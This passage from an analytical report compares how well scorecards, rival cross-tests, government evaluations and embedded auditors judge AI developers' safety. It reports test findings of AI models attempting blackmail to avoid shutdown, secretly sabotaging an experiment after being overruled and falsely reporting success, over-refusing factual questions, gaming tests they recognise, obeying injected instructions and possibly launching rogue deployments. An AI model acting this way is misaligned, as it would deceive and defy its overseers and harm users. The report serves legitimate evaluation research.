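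Turnover among reviewers could explain part of the changes. Two of the eight experts on the December panel left and one joined, so six people served on both. Each reviewer has more influence because not everyone grades every domain. If three reviewers grade a domain and someone who would give a company a D replaces someone who gave it a B, the company's domain score falls by 0.67 and its overall score by 0.11.

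The survey is a more likely cause. xAI answered it in December but not in July, and Meta did the reverse. xAI's grades fell most in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D), which together account for roughly 0.33 of the 0.52 points it lost. Meta improved most in information sharing, from D− to D+. Much of the unpublished evidence in these areas comes from the survey, and 16 of its 35 questions concern whistleblowing policies.

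Not answering the survey can lower a company's grade in two ways. The direct effect is that answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, a company that didn't answer would lose at most 0.43 points in that domain and 0.07 overall. The overall loss is small, but it equals xAI's lead over Meta in December. The indirect effect is probably larger, because reviewers have less evidence of a company's good practices if it has neither published them nor described them in the survey.

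In July, the five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Companies that answered also took all the top places in December. Answering may have raised their grades, or careful companies may be more willing to answer. If answering did raise grades, a funder who also marks a company down for refusing the survey is penalizing it twice.

The survey doesn't explain every change in score. DeepSeek answered neither time, yet its score nearly tripled between July and December 2025 and then fell by more than half. Some changes also reflect what the companies did. The Institute credits Meta with running more internal and external tests and adding detail to its safety framework. Reviewers criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could automate AI research. If the Institute released the grades of the six reviewers who served on both panels, outsiders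 could at least separate the effects of changes in the panel from those of changes in the evidence.

Not responding lowers a company's score less in the Transparency Index, because its researchers fill the gaps from public sources. Anthropic submitted no report in 2025 and still scored higher than Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which did. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

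### What ratings of corporate sustainability suggest

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared how six agencies rated the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. For governance alone, the average was only 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Berg and colleagues explain that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while ESG performance depends on values that differ and change. AI safety is more like ESG performance, since people use the word "safety" in several senses.

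To find out why the agencies disagreed, they sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

- *Measurement* accounted for 56 percent. Two agencies may both assess how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- *Scope* accounted for 38 percent. One agency may include lobbying while another ignores it.
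- *Weights* accounted for only 6 percent. Agencies may measure the same things but disagree about how much each one matters.

These shares don't carry over directly to AI. They varied greatly even among the ESG agencies, and scope alone explained 81 percent of the disagreement between one pair. The AI scorecards have a higher average correlation than the ESG agencies, about 0.80 compared with 0.54, but this doesn't show that they are more reliable, because the average comes from a handful of companies, some of which have very different scores. For the three leaders, the correlation between the Safety Index and AI Lab Watch is 0.50, and with only three companies it could take just four values.

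Differences in scope are the easiest source of disagreement to examine, because all four AI scorecards publish what they assess. These differences explain much of the disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind. The Safety Index puts Google DeepMind 0.69 points ahead of Meta overall, but the companies are one step apart (C to C−) on safety frameworks, the only subject SaferAI grades. Most of Google DeepMind's lead comes from subjects SaferAI leaves out.

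Weights can change the ranking when two companies are nearly tied. If SaferAI cut governance from 25 percent of the total to below about 19 percent and divided the remaining weight equally among the other categories, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. The gaps are larger in AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman gives risk assessment 27 percent of the weight and planning 6 percent, but weighting all seven categories equally would leave Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the same order.

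Differences in what the scorecards measure are harder to see from a final score. In July 2025, xAI scored 28 percent for sharing information about risks in AI Lab Watch, more than twice Google DeepMind's 13 percent. Five months later it tied for last place in the Transparency Index. Both scorecards assess openness, but Stein-Perlman graded openness about risks and incidents, which make up only a small part of the Transparency Index. A reader comparing companies on openness therefore has to decide which kinds of information they should disclose.

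Readers can trace such differences in SaferAI's published scores, but because of the Safety Index's confidential grades, they can't tell whether a difference within a domain comes from measurement or weights.

Those grades may also reflect a halo effect. Berg and colleagues found that an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. This tendency explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores, after they accounted for the company and the category. Anthropic's high grades across most of the Safety Index could reflect good practice in many areas or reviewers' favorable overall impression of the company. Publishing each reviewer's grades, even without names, would help readers tell which.

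Stein-Perlman was cautious about scoring a company's safety practices with a number at all. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the current version of AI Lab Watch, he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers", though he considered them much better than nothing. He saw the site mainly as a collection of information.

### Paperwork and practice

The main objection to the scorecards is that graders reward companies for producing documents. A large company can hire people to write a detailed safety policy, answer surveys and sign voluntary codes without making its models any safer.

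The Safety Index contains evidence for this objection. Its reviewers found that several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, had records on employees who raised concerns that didn't match their written policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but Meta was enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. The Institute concludes that public commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. The reviewers could consider such conduct only because it had become public, so a company that silenced its employees more effectively might have received a better grade.

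Defenders of scorecards reply that nobody can check a practice that a company hasn't disclosed. xAI's draft safety framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August. Outsiders could notice this only because xAI had published the draft. A written policy can also give a regulator something to enforce. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

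This reply justifies some credit for disclosure, but not full credit. Publishing a test lets others check it, and the company deserves more credit once someone independent has done so. Disclosure can also be private, so a company with a poor public score could still prove its case to a government or an embedded evaluator that sees its confidential records.

The objection is therefore strongest when someone uses a scorecard to choose between two companies that both publish a lot, and weaker when one company publishes almost nothing. That company may still be careful, but it has given outsiders little reason to believe so.

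### Whether high scores predict safer conduct

No published study appears to have tested whether companies with high scores later have fewer incidents or keep more of their promises. The closest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which broke the promises companies made in 2023 into 30 indicators and gave a company a point for each one its public documents showed it had met. The scorecards use the same kind of evidence, so a company that publishes a lot would tend to do well on both. A correlation between them therefore wouldn't show that scorecards predict conduct.

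A better test would compare one year's scores with the next year's incidents. Researchers would have to adjust for how many people use each company's models, since a popular chatbot has more opportunities to cause harm. They would also need incident data that doesn't depend on companies reporting their own incidents, or the most open companies would look the most dangerous. Because the Safety Index now includes past incidents in its grades, they would have to count only incidents that happened after the grading.

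The four companies that the Institute criticised for weakening their promises to pause are also the four highest-ranked in its Index. But DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral had published no safety framework in which to make a comparable promise, so the overlap doesn't show that high scores predict broken promises. A fair test would compare companies that had made the same promise, using grades from before any of them had kept or broken it.

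Even a well-designed test would have little statistical power. With nine companies, the rank correlation between scores and later conduct would have to be about 0.7 to pass the usual 5 percent test of significance. Credit agencies, by contrast, can check their ratings against repayment records for thousands of loans. The catastrophes that matter most to someone considering deference have not happened, so researchers would have to use smaller incidents instead. A company that prevents those may still be unprepared for a much more capable model.

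## Tests run on a rival's models

Scorecards depend heavily on what developers publish about themselves. A developer can also test a rival's models, since anyone can buy access to a public model. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did this by agreement. Each ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had released, and both published their results in August.

The two companies weren't on good terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools that same month because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

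### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their own models that would have interrupted the tests. Customers using the ordinary products might therefore have found it harder to get harmful help than the testers did.

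The table shows which models did best and worst in five areas. Scheming here means covert misconduct, such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on it. Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong or deluded.

| Behaviour | Tester | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a business's instructions when a user tries to override them | OpenAI | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, slightly ahead of o3 | OpenAI's other models |
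| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Avoiding scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 and o4-mini |
| Refusing to help with misuse | Anthropic | o3 and Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Anthropic | o3 | Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |

For the jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 questions that its policies forbid a model to answer and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini and were most vulnerable to requests in the past tense. But after reading the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one simulated case, a landlord who despised elderly and disabled people asked what to tell applicants, and the grader marked Opus 4's answer as a failure even though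 it advised applying the same criteria to everyone.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, had designed the scheming test. Each model attempted 13 simulated tasks 100 times each. In one task, the researchers gave the model an impossible programming job and checked whether it falsely claimed to have finished. Scheming rates varied a lot from task to task, but OpenAI found almost no difference between its own models and its rival's.

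OpenAI also asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of them. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models did, but it also made more false statements. o3 might be the better choice for people who can easily check its answers, and a model that declines for those who can't.

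Anthropic relied mostly on simulated conversations. According to a summary of its results, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude generated thousands of them, and another agent carried out 50 longer investigations of each model. In these simulations, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Opus 4 was more resistant but sometimes complied. Every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

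Anthropic's own models did worse on some measures. Its researchers found o3 better aligned than Opus 4 in most respects, meaning it behaved more as its developers and users would want. The Claude models also succeeded more often at hidden sabotage, though mainly because they were generally better at long tasks. After allowing for ability, the researchers found o4-mini relatively effective at sabotage.

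Some of the two companies' results seem to conflict. The model o4-mini was among the most robust in OpenAI's jailbreak test but among the most compliant in Anthropic's misuse test. OpenAI disguised forbidden questions with known tricks, whereas Anthropic often asked directly after giving the model permissive instructions. Each company also found that the other's models refused too much. OpenAI criticised Claude's refusals of factual questions, and Anthropic found that o3 wrongly refused in about 4 percent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. Someone who read only OpenAI's results would therefore have disagreed with someone who read only Anthropic's about which models were too cautious.

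### How the choice of tests affects the result

OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". It had found many of its test prompts by attacking its own models. It had also developed almost all the scheming tasks against its smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This puts the tester's own models at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each fall for 10 percent of all possible tricks, and a trick that works on A is no more likely than any other to work on B. If A's developer collects 50 tricks that work on A and tries them on B, A will fail all 50 and B only about five, even though the models are equally safe.

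Training can bias the result the other way. A developer tends to train against the behaviours it tests for, so its model may do unusually well on those tests. For example, model A might fail 2 percent of its developer's tests and 15 percent of new tests, while model B fails 10 percent of both. A's developer would find that A fails a fifth as often as B, even though A fails more often than B on new tests. Nobody measured either effect in the 2025 exchange, so outsiders can't tell which company the choice of tests favoured.

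Anthropic's critics suspect this second bias. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* argues that cheating on tests is harder to spot in Anthropic's models and is still "pretty bad but less bad than OpenAI", citing measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), among other evidence. It calls for third parties to confirm that Anthropic isn't training against tests of alignment. The suspicion is unproven, and outsiders could settle it only by inspecting how Anthropic trains its models.

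The testers also knew their own models better. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that departed from OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results. OpenAI left out a kind of instruction called a developer message because Claude had no equivalent. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, adding that message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Leaving it out made the inputs more equal but made OpenAI's models look worse than they would in many real products.

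Mistakes in a test can cause incidents that look like the model's fault alone. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found a case in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were meant to attack. Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case a week earlier. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards.

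Despite these problems, results that go against the tester's interest deserve some weight. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4, which a company that wanted only to advertise its models would be very unlikely to publish. OpenAI likewise reported that Claude was better at keeping to instructions than its own models. But unfavorable results did OpenAI less harm than they might have, because it had released GPT-5 by then and could say that the new model had improved.

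Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second exchange up to July 2026. Its later comparisons, such as the January 2026 update to its testing tool Petri, were one-sided, with Anthropic testing its own and other companies' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) was the widest of these comparisons, covering 14 models from six developers. Lynch, Hughes and their colleagues came from Anthropic, UK AISI and two other organisations. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the results, so at least Claude was not judging its own behaviour.

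### Governments as testers

A government institute has no model to sell, but it may want its own country's models to win. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey them as agents built on the American models, and in the simulation they sent fraudulent emails and stole login details.

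The national interest was clear from the announcement. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that the report showed "American AI dominates", and NIST says CAISI's purpose includes advancing American leadership in AI. CAISI also chose to test whether models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, a measure that only a Chinese developer was likely to do badly on. NIST mentions no matching test for American political narratives. That choice doesn't undermine the jailbreak result, however, and grading errors or small differences in set-up probably can't explain a gap of 86 percentage points.

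CAISI's later work includes some results favorable to Chinese developers. In spring 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in ability but more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model's safeguards and security "mixed". None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other models that anyone can download, but not as long as the American ones. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and it refused none of ten tasks that required writing code to exploit a security flaw.

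For these safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through cloud services with their developers' filters switched on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding any filters. The comparison is fair for a business that plans to download the model, which Z.ai chose to allow. It is less useful for judging how carefully Z.ai runs its own service, because CAISI didn't test that service and the results might have been different.

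UK AISI joined CAISI in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. This time the testers wanted to know how well each model could attack computers, so they switched the American models' filters off. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
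| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Flaws in Chrome's V8 software, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it liked | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best public models had done so in six and seven. The network had no human defenders, so a real company might have stopped more of these attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of them. Moonshot's model was therefore less capable of carrying out the attack than the American models, but its weak safeguards left that ability open to misuse. A ranking of the developers needs to account for both what their models can do and what they refuse to do.

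This result also can't be used to choose among American developers, because the top American models in the comparison were unnamed, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. NIST lists CAISI evaluations in 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models. A funder deciding between OpenAI and Anthropic learns little from these evaluations, although the same methods could be used to compare the two.

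Small differences between models' scores are also weak evidence that the models differ. On a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint one, both published in July 2026. A three-point lead over a rival could likewise come from differences between rounds of testing.

Political pressure on testers is likely to grow. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and its first group of recommendations was about building an American alternative. The warning may be right, but it also gives sceptics a reason to dismiss any good result for a Chinese model.

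Testers with different national interests can check one another. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but that the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit weak monitoring and, in long tasks, obey deceptive instructions. The group had little patriotic reason to invent faults in a Chinese model. However, the Chinese and American testers measured different things, so their results don't directly confirm each other.

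### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it can distort a comparison between two developers' models if one is better at it than the other.

Lynch and colleagues tested whether AI models would secretly sabotage an experiment they disagreed with. In a simulated AI company, the model under test worked as a research agent and had objected to an experiment on another model's ability to examine itself, but its manager had overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs. In one, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that the job had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 made one secret change, and the other ten models made none.

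In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five runs, and no model from another developer did so in more than two.

To see how such a difference could mislead, suppose a model recognises the test in a share *n* of runs, and misbehaves at a rate *u* when it doesn't recognise the test and *v* when it does. The tester observes a misconduct rate of (1 − *n*)*u* + *nv*. Now suppose models A and B both misbehave in 20 percent of the runs in which they don't recognise the test, but A recognises it in 60 percent of runs and B in 5 percent.

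| Effect of recognising the test | Observed misconduct, A | Observed misconduct, B |
|---|---|---|
| None (*v* = 20%) | 20% | 20% |
| The model always behaves well (*v* = 0%) | 8% | 19% |
| The model misbehaves more, for instance because it treats the scenario as fiction (*v* = 40%) | 32% | 21% |

The two models are equally safe when they don't suspect a test, but A can look much safer or much more dangerous than B. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results don't show which row applies to it. It committed sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues consider such a small difference weak evidence either way.

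A tester could compare only the runs in which neither model mentioned a test. In the example, that would correctly show both at 20 percent, but the method fails if a model recognises the test without mentioning it. Models from different developers may also differ in how openly they reason. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception when it deceived. Discarding runs that mention a test could therefore correct the results for one company's models but not the other's.

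The differences also change quickly. In June 2026 the laboratory Neo Research reported that Chinese models could tell when they were being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. A developer's models could therefore seem safer from one round of tests to the next only because they had become better at recognising the tests.

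The same doubt applies to claims about better training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that special training cut covert misconduct from 13 to 0.4 percent of tests in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that part of the drop may have come from the models becoming more aware that they were being tested. A rival that wanted to copy the method would need to know how large that part was.

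### From one model to the next

Even a well-designed test measures only a particular version of a model. In the scenario with the research agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told its team each time. Opus 4.7 interfered in two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in seven, and GPT-5.4 in five. The two Anthropic versions differed more from each other than either did from OpenAI's models, so the developer was a poor guide to how its next model would behave.

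Twenty runs are also too few to rule out rare misconduct. If a model never commits sabotage in 20 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sabotage rate still extends to about 16 percent. Lynch and colleagues say they refined the scenario mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that a different version might have revealed misconduct in other models. They advise against using the results to rank developers.

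A business choosing a model for customer service can still use a result like CAISI's 94 percent for DeepSeek if it plans to use the tested version in a similar way. A government can also test whether a product will help an amateur make a weapon. In both cases the decision is about a model the tester can examine.

These tests are much less useful to a developer considering whether to step aside. OpenAI's 2025 tests could show that Claude followed a business's instructions, but not whether Anthropic would delay a more capable Claude that failed the same test, or what Anthropic would do if a competitor was about to overtake it. They also couldn't cover any model that Anthropic hadn't released.

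Taking part in an exchange provides some evidence about the company itself, since it lets a rival publish embarrassing results. But a rival can test a public model without permission, so a careless developer would have risked little by agreeing to the 2025 exchange. Letting a competitor test the next model before its release, with a promise to publish the results whatever they were, would be stronger evidence, because a careless developer would risk more by agreeing to it.

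## Audits by outsiders with inside access

Tests of a rival's public models don't cover the models it keeps for its own staff or how it monitors those models. Since 2023, developers have gradually let outside assessors see more of both. But an assessor with good access can't tell the public much if the developer controls what the assessor publishes, so the terms of publication matter as much as the access.

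### From testing models to checking arguments

Since launching GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release. By the time of GPT-5, according to OpenAI, outsiders were testing how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived people or undermined their oversight, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computers. These tests supplemented OpenAI's own. METR called its tests of GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots and said nobody should consider either model audited.

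Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. The danger depends partly on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo adds that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is sound.

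In its risk reports, Anthropic gave outsiders a written argument to check. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage means actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For a similar report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR (2026) five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR reviewed both the February report and a later draft, and explained how its two reviews differed.

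METR's May 2026 review gave several reasons why Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also did not account for the possibility that models could speed up AI research substantially before they fully automated it.

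METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field.

This published disagreement is some evidence that METR is independent, but its strength depends on how much the criticism hurt Anthropic. Suppose an independent reviewer criticises a report's reasoning in 50 percent of reviews, and a reviewer who wants to please the company does so in 20 percent, to appear independent. If we were 50 percent confident that a reviewer was independent, one such criticism would raise our confidence to 71 percent. If an independent reviewer rejected the company's conclusion in 10 percent of reviews and a compliant one in only 1 percent, a rejection would raise it from 50 to 91 percent. In May METR criticised the reasoning but accepted the conclusion, which hurts a company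 less than a rejection would.

METR went further in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The suggestion that Anthropic may have missed its own threshold is more awkward for the company than criticism of a weak survey, which it can repair in its next report.

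A funder who judged developers by the number of METR's criticisms would be unfair to Anthropic. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and no review of a risk report by any other single developer. Anthropic has received more published criticism of this kind partly because it has submitted more for review.

### Four companies in one report

METR had its most direct opportunity to compare developers in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each also provided non-public information about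 what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand determined efforts to shut it down. It expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

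METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some reports for approval. But the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR was unusually frank about the pilot's limits, and wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR wrote each participant a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could have read an unwelcome assessment and then left. The four named companies all stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company joined and left. METR also wrote the private reports knowing that the recipients could still withdraw.

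Companies could also remove or anonymise their information, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the change highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. If a report attributes a bad practice to one unnamed participant out of four, a reader with no other information can only assign each company a 25 percent chance of being responsible.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. This is reasonable in a report about the whole industry, but it removes information that readers need to compare companies. Suppose METR had five such claims about company A and one about company B, and each had a 60 percent chance of being true. A would have three real faults on average and B fewer than one, but readers would see no difference between them.

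METR also "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". The report's conclusion therefore applies to the four companies together and can't support a claim that any one of them was more or less safe than the others.

METR had a good reason not to rank the companies. It depends on their consent, and a company that expected to come last would have reason to leave. If METR had insisted on a ranking, it might have been left with only the two or three most confident companies. But others could compare the companies without repeating all the work, because METR has already written a private report on each one. A government or a large funder could ask each developer for its copy. A refusal wouldn't prove that the contents were bad, but they could weigh it like any other refusal to disclose.

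### Employee-like access at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic before the company announced a standing arrangement. In spring 2026, one of them spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. A larger team began work on August 12, a month before Amodei publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access close to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace and let them use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting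 firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. An announcement of "embedded evaluators" can therefore cover quite different arrangements, even within one company.

In its November 5 assessment, an early test of what such access could produce, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

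METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

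These numbers matter to a rival because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay can take effect once progress doubles in speed. METR's confidence interval includes values both below and above that threshold.

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was plausible it had passed a factor of two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

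Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to the threshold. Nobody scoring developers from public documents could have detected this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text but allowed an embarrassing comparison to appear, which is modest evidence that it didn't use redaction simply to protect its reputation.

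However, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

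Readers' confidence in the conclusion then depends on their confidence in METR. Suppose an independent evaluator that has seen everything is right 90 percent of the time about whether a risk is low, and a compliant one always calls it low. A reader who starts at 50 percent and is sure that the evaluator is independent should become 90 percent confident after a finding of low risk. A reader who is only 80 percent sure of the evaluator's independence should become 77 percent confident. Even if independent evaluators never made mistakes, the second reader should be no more than 83 percent confident without seeing the evidence.

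Competitors can read METR's estimate when judging whether Anthropic's promises to delay should already apply, but they can't examine the strongest grounds for the estimate.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a separate task. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. The table compares the terms of two of these agreements to METR's terms at Anthropic.

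| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much AI speeds up research (first major assessment) | Whether models might work against their developers unnoticed | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Team and time | Six people in a continuing arrangement | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
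| Main limit on publication | Anthropic can remove sensitive non-public information | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may disclose about limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether it mattered | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

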